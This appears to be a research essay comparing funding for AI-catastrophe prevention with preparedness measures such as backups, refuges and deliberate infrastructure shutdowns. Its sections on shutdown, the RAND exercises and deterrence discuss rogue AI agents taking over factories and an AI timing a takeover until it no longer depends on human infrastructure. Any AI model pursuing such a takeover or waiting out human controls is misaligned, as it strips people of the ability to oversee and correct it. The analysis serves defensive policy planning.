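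Thorstad leaves open the reply most relevant to AI, which is that a well-controlled AI might manage all the other dangers and end the risky period. He considers this possibility too complicated to settle in the paper. The repeated-risk formula makes a similar assumption, that a civilization that avoids an AI catastrophe has a safe future. If AI does not make the world safe, the expected value of the future is lower for both the original civilization and the recovered one.

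A shorter future reduces the value of prevention and preparedness by about the same proportion, so it does little to change which is better. The refuge would still be valuable. A future of four centuries, with ten billion lives in each, would contain 40 billion lives, and the two basis points that the refuge saves in the invented example would be worth eight million of them. That is far less than the 20 billion in the longer future, but far more than a twentieth of a life.

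Slow rebuilding could greatly reduce this figure. If it took 20 centuries and the risk stayed at 20 per cent a century, the survivors would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finishing. But the risk would probably be lower for most of that time, because a small farming society could not build the technologies that pessimists fear.

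## How preparedness affects prevention

Preparedness may change the probability of catastrophe, *p*, although the comparison so far has assumed that only prevention can. An AI might be less willing to attempt a takeover if people could cope with switching off the power, but a government with food in store might take more risks with AI. Preparations are also useful in disasters unrelated to AI.

As before, *L* is the share of long-term value that a catastrophe destroys on average. Let *L′* be the smaller share it destroys once preparations are in place, δ the change in *p* that the preparations cause, and *B* the value they save in other disasters. Then

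gain from preparedness = p · (L − L′) − δ · L′ + B

The first term is the gain calculated earlier. In the invented example, *p* is 10 per cent and the $100 million programme lowers the loss from 0.92 to 0.91, so the gain is ten basis points. The second term can easily exceed the first, because the programme removes only about a hundredth of the damage from each catastrophe, while each additional catastrophe does almost the full damage.

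### Making a shutdown affordable

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a damaging shutdown of infrastructure if food, medicine and power have backups. He thinks they should order a shutdown only when the threat outweighs the damage the shutdown would do, so backups that reduce the damage let them act earlier. Denkenberger and colleagues had already listed a deliberate shutdown to stop a rogue AI among the ways the world might lose electricity. The radios and farming instructions they propose for a solar storm are therefore among the backups Gruetzemacher wants.

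*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers a scenario in which AI systems cause blackouts that leave 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union unmet for three months. It values the missing electricity at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. The two regions use roughly 6.5 billion megawatt-hours a year, so the blackouts would cost between about $0.8 trillion and $3.7 trillion. At the same prices, a complete shutdown for three months would cost $16 trillion or more. These prices are based on outages of 8 to 16 hours, so they leave out starvation.

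The invented example shows how much backups might change the decision. Suppose a complete shutdown leaves society in the same state as a partial loss of control, with a 50 per cent chance of recovering to 0.8 of its former value. The shutdown then preserves an expected 0.4 of long-term value and gives up 0.6. A leader who cares only about long-term value should order it if the AI would otherwise have more than a 60 per cent chance of taking power permanently. The preparedness programme raises the chance of recovery to 55 per cent, which lowers this threshold to 56 per cent.

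The lower threshold is of little benefit to such a leader. It changes the decision only when the danger is between 56 and 60 per cent, where acting and waiting are almost equally good. Gruetzemacher's argument is much stronger if leaders are too hesitant to begin with. Many probably would be, since they would have to accept that people will certainly die to avert a danger that some of their advisers doubt. If the danger is 80 per cent, a hesitant leader who waits preserves 0.2 of long-term value on average, while one who orders a shutdown with backups preserves 0.44.

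The closest evidence comes from exercises at RAND, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). There were four runs of a scenario with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and most of the others analysts. Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

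All four groups wanted to shut down systems that might be infected. They were unsure how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, and they asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. This fits Gruetzemacher's account, but no group played the scenario with backups already in place, so it does not show that backups would have changed anyone's decision. Smith and colleagues suggest that later runs could include investments in protecting infrastructure, which would test this better.

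### Detection and an AI that can still be stopped

Backups can affect the decision to shut down only if somebody notices the danger in time. In the RAND exercises, participants first had to work out who was attacking. They considered an attack by China an act of war, but wanted China's help against a rogue AI. They thought these responses were incompatible, so a wrong guess could waste the time in which a shutdown would still work.

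Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection, but he says a complete shutdown would require extremely high confidence, which may be hard to reach quickly. He also warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. He expects that, unless regulation changes, only AI developers will be able to catch a hostile system early enough to stop it without wider restrictions on infrastructure.

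It must also still be possible to stop the AI. Many participants in the exercises thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as widely as in the scenario. In that case, backups would reduce the suffering caused by a failed shutdown, but they would not return control to people.

A rough calculation puts these conditions together. In the invented example, 80 per cent of catastrophes end in extinction or disempowerment. Suppose people notice 30 per cent of those in time, could still stop the AI in 30 per cent of the cases they notice, and have leaders who would act only with backups in 20 per cent of the cases that remain. Each success preserves 0.44 of long-term value, so the gain is

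0.10 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.44 = 0.063%

or 6.3 basis points. Some of the additional shutdowns would be mistakes. If leaders act when they are 80 per cent sure, they order one needless shutdown for every four useful ones, and each needless one destroys 0.56 of long-term value. That costs 2 basis points and leaves a net gain of about 4, on top of the programme's original 10. If people notice only 3 per cent of the cases in time, the net gain falls below half a basis point.

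The factors that make up the gain are multiplied together, so better detection makes backups more valuable. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would need at least $84 million a year for its AI readiness tasks, more than five times the $15 million that IFP gives as the centre's current budget.

The benefit also depends on the kind of incident. Gruetzemacher wants automatic cut-offs for most accidental losses of control. No leader has to authorise these, so backups would not affect whether a cut-off is triggered, but they would still help people live through the disruption.

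### Deterring an AI

Gruetzemacher argues that preparations could even discourage an AI from attempting a takeover. A threat to shut down infrastructure is not credible if the shutdown would starve the people making the threat. If those people have backups, an AI considering a takeover has to take the threat seriously, and its plan is less certain to succeed.

Deterrence would make δ negative. If it lowered the probability of catastrophe by one hundredth, from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, it would save another 9.1 basis points and almost double the programme's value. Nobody has measured such an effect.

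The deterrence argument requires an AI that knows about the preparations, plans ahead and has something to lose. An AI about to be replaced has little to lose, and a more patient one might wait until it no longer needs human power stations or factories. The delay would give people more time for alignment research, but if they didn't use it, the eventual takeover would be harder to reverse, and deterrence would have turned a possible partial loss of control into a total one.

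### Moral hazard

People who have protection against a harm may do less to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard. Denkenberger and colleagues include it in their 2021 model as a loss in the net effectiveness of preparations. In the version based partly on the conference poll, the input ranges from −3 to +3 per cent and averages zero. Sandberg's version fixes it at zero.

They support these numbers with two opposing arguments but no data. Governments and companies that knew of a backup plan might spend less on protecting the grid against solar storms and cyberattacks. But a terrorist group that wanted to destroy civilization might not attack if it knew that civilization would survive. The second argument applies Gruetzemacher's deterrence to human attackers, and it explains why the range includes negative values.

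The invented programme's value depends heavily on what the 3 per cent refers to. If moral hazard removes 3 per cent of the programme's benefit, the programme loses only 0.3 of its 10 basis points. If moral hazard makes catastrophes 3 per cent more frequent, *p* rises from 10 per cent to 10.3 and the loss is 27 basis points, so the programme does more harm than good.

In general, a programme that prevents a share *m* of the damage breaks even when catastrophes become more frequent by

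m / (1 − m)

The table applies this to the two estimates for a global loss of industry and to the invented example.

| Programme | Share of damage prevented | Rise in frequency that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of industry, conference poll | 40% | 67% |
| Loss of industry, Sandberg | 3% | 3.1% |
| Invented AI example | 1.1% | 1.1% |

A very effective programme could still produce a net gain despite a good deal of carelessness, but the invented programme would lose its whole gain if *p* rose from 10 per cent to just 10.11 per cent.

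A 1.1 per cent rise in AI risk would undo roughly $350 million of safety research, based on Denkenberger and colleagues' input that $100 million of research removes about 0.3 per cent of the risk. Radios and farming instructions seem unlikely to cause such a rise, because few people who build AI would know about them. A national shutdown plan is more worrying, because a company that believes the government can stop a runaway system has less reason to delay a release. The plan would also have to be well known to deter an AI, and that publicity could make people complacent.

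Unlike a public food reserve, which protects everyone, a private bunker may make a company head or politician with a place in it feel safer without reducing the danger to everyone else.

Resilience might also replace prevention because people think it is the better policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. It argues that drastic measures based on the assumption that superintelligent AI would be hard to control would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Gruetzemacher, who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, recommends resilience partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development. A government looking for the easier option could adopt resilience and neglect prevention.

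Preparedness can also take money from prevention. δ should include only the money that other people divert, because a donor comparing the two has already counted the alternative use of their own. If the hypothetical $100 million programme led others to cut $10 million from equally effective prevention, the loss would be about 0.9 basis points, far less than the harm from even a 1 per cent rise in *p*.

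### Benefits in other disasters

Food plans and backup radios would help after a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a solar storm, whether or not people lose control of AI. Alignment research would help in such disasters only if it led to a controllable AI that helped people avoid or survive them.

The probabilities are very uncertain. Denkenberger and colleagues cite estimates that put the annual chance of a solar storm as strong as the one that damaged telegraph lines in 1859 at anywhere from 0.033 per cent to more than 1 per cent. They also cite a model that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 1.7 per cent a year. They knew of no numerical estimates for a coordinated cyberattack or a pandemic that stops industry.

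Their two sets of inputs give very different values for *B*. Preparing for a global loss of industry saves about 0.4 basis points with Sandberg's figures and 48 with the poll's. The resilience measures in the invented example save 8 basis points after an AI catastrophe, so the benefit in other disasters could be a twentieth of that or six times as much. With the poll's figures, most of the benefit of these measures would come from disasters unrelated to AI.

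An estimate has to assign each event to a single cause to count these benefits only once. Otherwise, it could count a nuclear war started by an AI as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear war, or a deliberate shutdown as both part of an AI catastrophe and a loss of industry. If a tenth of the expected losses of industry would be deliberate shutdowns to counter AI, and the estimate already includes them under AI catastrophes, *B* should cover only the other nine tenths.

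A donor who pays for the whole programme should compare its full cost with its combined benefits. If a government would pay for food preparations anyway because of nuclear war, a donor concerned about AI should count only the cost of adapting them and the extra protection this provides. For example, the donor might pay for a way to check that radio messages come from people and not from an AI. Supplies used up in one disaster are unavailable for the next, while instructions and trained people can help more than once.

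Moral hazard applies to these disasters too. A government that expects to be able to feed its people after a nuclear war might be more willing to risk one, which would reduce *B*.

### Ordinary AI incidents

Preparations may also pay off in AI failures far too small to threaten civilization. In 2025 RAND published a cost-benefit framework for deciding when preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks is worth the cost. Its scenarios include incidents that cost from millions to billions of dollars or more. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, builds on that work and argues that such incidents may become a normal part of using AI. For comparison, he cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled computers around the world in 2024 and cost about $13 billion. Cutting the cost of one such failure by 1 per cent would save $130 million,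 more than the hypothetical programme costs. Backup communications might contribute to that saving, but stored food would not.

Jackson also argues that resilience could decide which countries gain most from AI. In his illustration, a country with 5 per cent lower incident costs eventually overtakes a rival that got advanced AI earlier. Small savings matter most when incident costs are nearly as large as the benefits. If AI brings a country $100 billion a year and incidents cost it $90 billion, a 5 per cent cut in those costs raises the net benefit from $10 billion to $14.5 billion.

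This gives governments a reason to pay for resilience even if they doubt that AI could take over. Resilience could also encourage them to deploy AI faster, since each failure would do less damage, and faster deployment might raise *p*. Jackson's savings are in dollars for people alive today, so they can't be added to *B*, which measures long-term value.

Spending on this kind of resilience is still small. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, industry-linked initiatives have announced commitments in the tens of millions of dollars, and current efforts are uneven and largely untested. The report's examples of resilience include screening orders for synthetic DNA, planning responses to cyberattacks, and teaching people to recognise AI-generated content. The first two could lower the chance that an AI's attack succeeds, but none would feed people during a long shutdown.

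## How the answer changes with the assumptions

Suppose a donor has $100 million for either prevention or resilience measures. As an illustration, take a 25 per cent chance that people lose control of AI while the preparations still work (*p*), a 10 per cent share of partial losses (*r*), and a recovered civilization worth 0.77 of one that never collapsed (*v*). The repeated-risk formula gives roughly that value when *p* is 25 per cent. If the money raises the chance of recovery by ΔR, it saves

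0.25 × 0.10 × 0.77 × ΔR ≈ 0.019 × ΔR

so each percentage point is worth about 1.9 basis points of long-term value.

### What resilience measures must achieve

At the low end of NunoSempere's range, prevention costs $1.8 million per basis point, so $100 million removes 56 basis points. Resilience measures would have to raise the chance of recovery by 29 percentage points to match that. At the high end, prevention costs $1.25 billion per basis point, so $100 million removes less than a tenth of a basis point. Resilience measures would then have to raise the chance of recovery by 0.04 percentage points.

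The table gives the break-even increase for three illustrative values of *r*. The $60 million price comes from the inputs to the 2022 study of resilient foods. The $100 million price is the least that Linch Zhang said he would pay for a basis point, so it is not an estimate of what safety research achieves.

| Price of prevention, per basis point | Increase needed if *r* is 1% | If *r* is 10% | If *r* is 30% |
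|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 million | Impossible (over 100 points) | 29 points | 9.6 points |
| $60 million | 8.7 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| $100 million | 5.2 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| $1.25 billion | 0.4 points | 0.04 points | 0.01 points |

Nobody has estimated how much $100 million would raise the chance of recovery from an AI catastrophe, but the inputs that Denkenberger and colleagues used for a global loss of industry can serve as a substitute. With the conference poll's answers, spending $30 million saves 6.4 per cent of long-term value per disaster. If *p* is 25 per cent and *r* is 10 per cent, this comes to 16 basis points, at a cost of about $1.9 million per basis point. With Sandberg's inputs, the cost is about $95 million per basis point.

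With the poll's inputs, resilience measures are therefore almost as cheap as the lowest price for prevention, while with Sandberg's they cost more than the $60 million price. Both figures are probably too favourable for an AI catastrophe.

### What a refuge must achieve

For a refuge, take a cost of $398 million and, again as illustrations, a 25 per cent share of extinctions (*e*), a 5 per cent chance that the refuge survives (*s*) and a 5 per cent chance that its occupants can then rebuild (*g*). It saves

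0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.77 ≈ 0.012%

or 1.2 basis points, at about $330 million each. The table varies the product of *s* and *g*.

| *s* × *g* (illustration) | Basis points saved | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 0.12 | $3.3 billion |
| 0.25% | 1.2 | $330 million |
| 2.5% | 12 | $33 million |

To match prevention at $60 million per basis point, the refuge would need an *s* × *g* of about 1.4 per cent, for example with *s* and *g* each about 12 per cent. To match prevention at $1.8 million per basis point, it would need a product of 46 per cent. These prices also depend on the refuge being cheap. If it costs $10 billion, the figure in the middle row rises to $8.3 billion per basis point.

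In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that people should probably act the same way whether they think a takeover has a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction. That is sound advice for someone choosing between prevention and resilience measures, but for a refuge, raising *e* from 10 to 90 per cent lowers the price of a basis point from about $830 million to $92 million. However, people who think extinction that likely usually expect a very capable AI, which would also be better at finding refuges, so *s* should fall as *e* rises.

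### If recovery is worth little

The value of preparedness is proportional to *v*. If *v* were 0.077 instead of 0.77, every break-even figure for resilience measures would be ten times as high, and the refuge would cost $3.3 billion per basis point. If *v* were zero, neither the resilience measures nor the refuge would have any long-term value. The value of prevention would rise by only about 4 per cent, because a catastrophe would destroy slightly more.

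*Odds of recovering values after collapse?* (Aldred, 2022) bears on how likely *v* is to be near zero. It asked readers to imagine 100 worlds in which nine tenths of humanity dies and technology later recovers fully. Aldred expected society's values to end up worse than ours in 50 worlds, similar in 20 and better in 30. One reader expected better values in 55 worlds and worse in 45, while another expected worse values in 69 and better in one.

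To turn these answers into a value of *v*, suppose that a world with better values is worth 1.5, one with similar values 1, and one with worse values 0, which is a harsh assumption about the worse worlds. Aldred's answer then averages 0.65 and the most pessimistic one about 0.3. Multiplying by 0.77 to account for the danger of facing AI again gives 0.5 and 0.24, so even the most pessimistic *v* is well above zero.

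In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) argues that earlier writers were too confident that values would get worse. Australia and New Zealand, both democracies, would be among the places least affected by a nuclear winter. OscarD also had an AI model list 74 major civilisations and found about four in which democracy arose independently, so a world with dozens of separate surviving societies would probably produce at least one democracy. The argument from geography may not apply to an AI catastrophe, since an AI has no particular reason to spare the Southern Hemisphere.

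David Denkenberger replied that even a temporary decline in values could become permanent if people built advanced AI before those values recovered. This seems the most plausible way for *v* to end up near zero. Besides providing food and radios, preparedness could therefore help survivors establish good government before they return to AI.

### If only people now alive count

Counting only present lives changes the result for refuges far more than for resilience measures. Suppose a partial loss of control kills two billion people and a complete takeover kills half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses. Preventing one basis point of risk then saves about 380,000 lives on average. To do as well as prevention at $100 million per basis point, the resilience measures would have to save about 0.8 per cent of the two billion. They would have to save 42 per cent if prevention costs $1.8 million per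 basis point, and 0.06 per cent if it costs $1.25 billion. These shares are only about one and a half times the increases in the chance of recovery needed in the earlier calculation.

If the refuge holds a hundred people, it saves a third of a life on average, at more than $1 billion per life. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one guided by strong longtermism. If they are right, leaving refuges out of public budgets would give up little of that reduction.

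### If preparedness changes the risk

Suppose the $100 million raises the chance of recovery by five percentage points, as in the invented example at the start. With the current values, the programme saves 9.6 basis points. But the preparations could also change *p*, the frequency of catastrophes. If they made people more careless and *p* rose from 25 per cent to 25.25 per cent, the extra catastrophes would lose 24 basis points and the programme would do net harm. If they deterred an AI and *p* fell by the same amount, the programme would save about 34 basis points. A rise in *p* from 25 per cent to only 25.1 per cent would cancel the gain.

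### Which assumptions matter most

The next table ranks the assumptions by how much varying each one from one end of its range to the other changes the comparison with prevention.

| Assumption | Range | Change in the comparison | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of prevention | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point | 700 times | Refuges and resilience |
| Refuge survives and occupants rebuild (*s* × *g*) | 0.025% to 2.5% (illustration) | 100 times | Refuges |
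| Value that resilience measures save per dollar | Sandberg's inputs to the poll's | 50 times | Resilience |
| Share of partial losses (*r*) | 1% to 30% (illustration) | 30 times | Resilience |
| Cost of a refuge | $398 million to $10 billion | 25 times | Refuges |
| Share of extinctions (*e*) | 10% to 90% (illustration) | 9 times | Refuges |
| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | 5% to 50% (illustration) | 5.5 times | Refuges and resilience |
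| Value of recovery (*v*) | 0.25 to 0.77 (illustration) | 3 times | Refuges and resilience |

The order of the rows depends partly on the ranges used. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that *r* is close to zero would put *r* at the top, because resilience measures would then be almost worthless however much prevention cost. The table has no row for the effect of preparedness on *p* because that effect can turn a gain into a loss, which can't be expressed as a multiple.

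*p* ranks low because, with prevention at a fixed price per basis point, a higher *p* makes preparedness more useful but also lowers *v*, and the two effects partly offset each other. To match prevention at $100 million per basis point, with *r* at 10 per cent, resilience measures must raise the chance of recovery by 2.1 percentage points if *p* is 5 per cent, 0.5 if it is 25, 0.4 if it is 50, and 0.5 if it is 75. Above about 25 per cent, disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is hardly affect the choice.

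Uncertainty about prevention affects the comparison more than any factor specific to preparedness. Better estimates of what refuges and food plans can do would not narrow the 700-fold range in the price of alignment research.

### Dividing a budget

All these comparisons are between giving the whole sum to one option and giving it all to the other. When returns diminish, a donor can often do more good by funding both. *Concave and convex altruism* gives the simplest case, in which two causes benefit from money in exactly the same way and each extra dollar does less good than the one before. Splitting the money equally then always does more good than splitting it unequally.

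Under logarithmic returns the best shares follow from a short calculation. Let *x* be everything anyone has spent on prevention and *y* everything anyone has spent on preparedness, and let the total value be

a · ln(x) + b · ln(y)

The next dollar is worth a/x in prevention and b/y in preparedness. If one of these is larger, moving a dollar there does more good, so the best division makes them equal:

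x / y = a / b

Each option's share of the total should therefore be proportional to *a* or *b*, which measure how much good doubling its spending would do. That good is the importance of the problem multiplied by its tractability, the fraction of the problem that a doubling would solve. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a cause that is 300 times more important than another but 100 times less tractable, and so should get three times as much money.

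To apply this to AI with illustrative numbers, suppose prevention has already received $3 billion and doubling that would save 36 basis points, which is about what the 2022 study's inputs imply. Suppose also that preparedness for an AI catastrophe has received $1 million and each doubling would save 1.5 basis points. The programme worth 9.6 basis points saves roughly that much per doubling as spending rises from $1 million to $100 million.

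The best split then gives prevention 24 times as much money as preparedness, or 96 per cent of the total. Prevention already has $3 billion, so preparedness should have $125 million. It has only $1 million, so the next dollar does 125 times as much good there as in prevention. A donor with $1 million does the most good by giving all of it to preparedness. A funder with $500 million does the most good by giving about $139 million to preparedness and $361 million to prevention, which brings past and new spending together to the 96 to 4 split.

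Most of the 24-fold difference comes from importance. If the chance of recovery is 50 per cent without preparations, making it certain would save 96 basis points, while removing the risk of catastrophe would save about 2,400. Doubling the resources solves about 1.5 per cent of either problem. The same post argues that problems are often similarly tractable. If a doubling typically solves a tenth of a problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable, and few such opportunities remain.

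The right budget for preparedness is sensitive to *r*. With $3 billion in prevention, it is $125 million if *r* is 10 per cent, $12.5 million if *r* is 1 per cent and $375 million if *r* is 30 per cent. Using Sandberg's inputs for what preparations achieve, and keeping *r* at 10 per cent, reduces it to about $8 million. In all these cases, preparedness should get more than the assumed $1 million, but prevention should get most of the total.

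The logarithmic rule can fail for the first dollars, and readers of the tractability post gave two examples. One pointed out that nobody had spent anything on a Covid vaccine when the disease appeared, yet doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have produced and distributed one, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Another had looked into making grants for adaptation to extreme heat and could not find any organisation to fund. Preparedness for an AI catastrophe could have the same difficulty, and the first million dollars might only pay people to design a programme.

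If the programme produces no benefit until it is fully funded, a funder large enough to pay for all of it has less reason to worry. The full $100 million would still buy 9.6 basis points, at about $10 million each, compared with $60 million each for prevention. A small donor would achieve nothing unless others funded the rest.

### Guesses, correlations and averages

Almost every number here is a guess, and varying one guess at a time does not test the model's structure. Alex Bates made this complaint about the study of resilient foods by Denkenberger and colleagues, which tried only a logarithmic relation between funding and benefit. Anca Hanea also asked how Denkenberger and colleagues knew that the model's structure was robust. They replied that an earlier version had counted only a collapse without recovery as a route to long-term harm, and that the newer one included more routes. Adding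 routes improves the model but does not show how much the results depend on its structure.

Correlations between the inputs can matter as much as the inputs themselves. Suppose a donor thinks two pictures of AI are equally likely. In one, *p* is 5 per cent and 19 per cent of losses are partial. In the other, *p* is 45 per cent and only 1 per cent are. The averages are 25 and 10 per cent, exactly as in the first example, and multiplying them gives a 2.5 per cent chance of a partial loss. The true average is

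(0.05 × 0.19 + 0.45 × 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.7%

so resilience measures are worth less than a third of what the averages suggest. The chance of recovery would have to rise by 1.9 points instead of 0.5 to match prevention at $100 million per basis point. People who think AI is very dangerous do tend to think a loss of control would be permanent, so this kind of error is likely.

Simulations can avoid combining all the worst guesses or all the best ones. A basis point costs about $300,000 if each of NunoSempere's inputs is set to the most favourable end of its range, and $10.5 billion if each is set to the least favourable end. His simulated range is much narrower because independent inputs are rarely all wrong in the same direction. If the inputs are correlated, part of that narrowing is unjustified.

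Even if the distribution is correct, the answer depends on the choice of average. NunoSempere's mean effect per dollar is 3.6 times his median effect, because the effect is extremely large in a few simulated cases. To match prevention, $100 million of resilience measures would have to raise the chance of recovery by 7 percentage points based on the mean effect, 1.9 points based on the median effect, or 0.0006 points based on the mean price. The mean effect is the right average for a donor who wants to do the most good.

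But the mean effect also rises when people become less sure. In a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that could vary by factors of ten, widening the range around the same median raises the mean. In Denkenberger and colleagues' poll-based model of preparing for a loss of industry, the 95th percentile is 8,000 times the 5th, and a lognormal distribution that wide has a mean about 40 times its median. With Sandberg's inputs, the 95th percentile is 80 times the 5th, and the mean would be about 2.4 times the median. Some of the poll's apparent advantage could therefore come from the wide range of its answers.

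One check is whether the rare high values are possible at all. With the values used here, a resilience programme can save at most 96 basis points, and a refuge at most about 480, even if it is certain to survive and its occupants are certain to rebuild. Prevention could in principle save 2,400. Very optimistic assumptions can therefore raise the average for alignment research far more than the average for food and radios, and a donor who relies on averages has to decide whether to believe those assumptions about alignment research.
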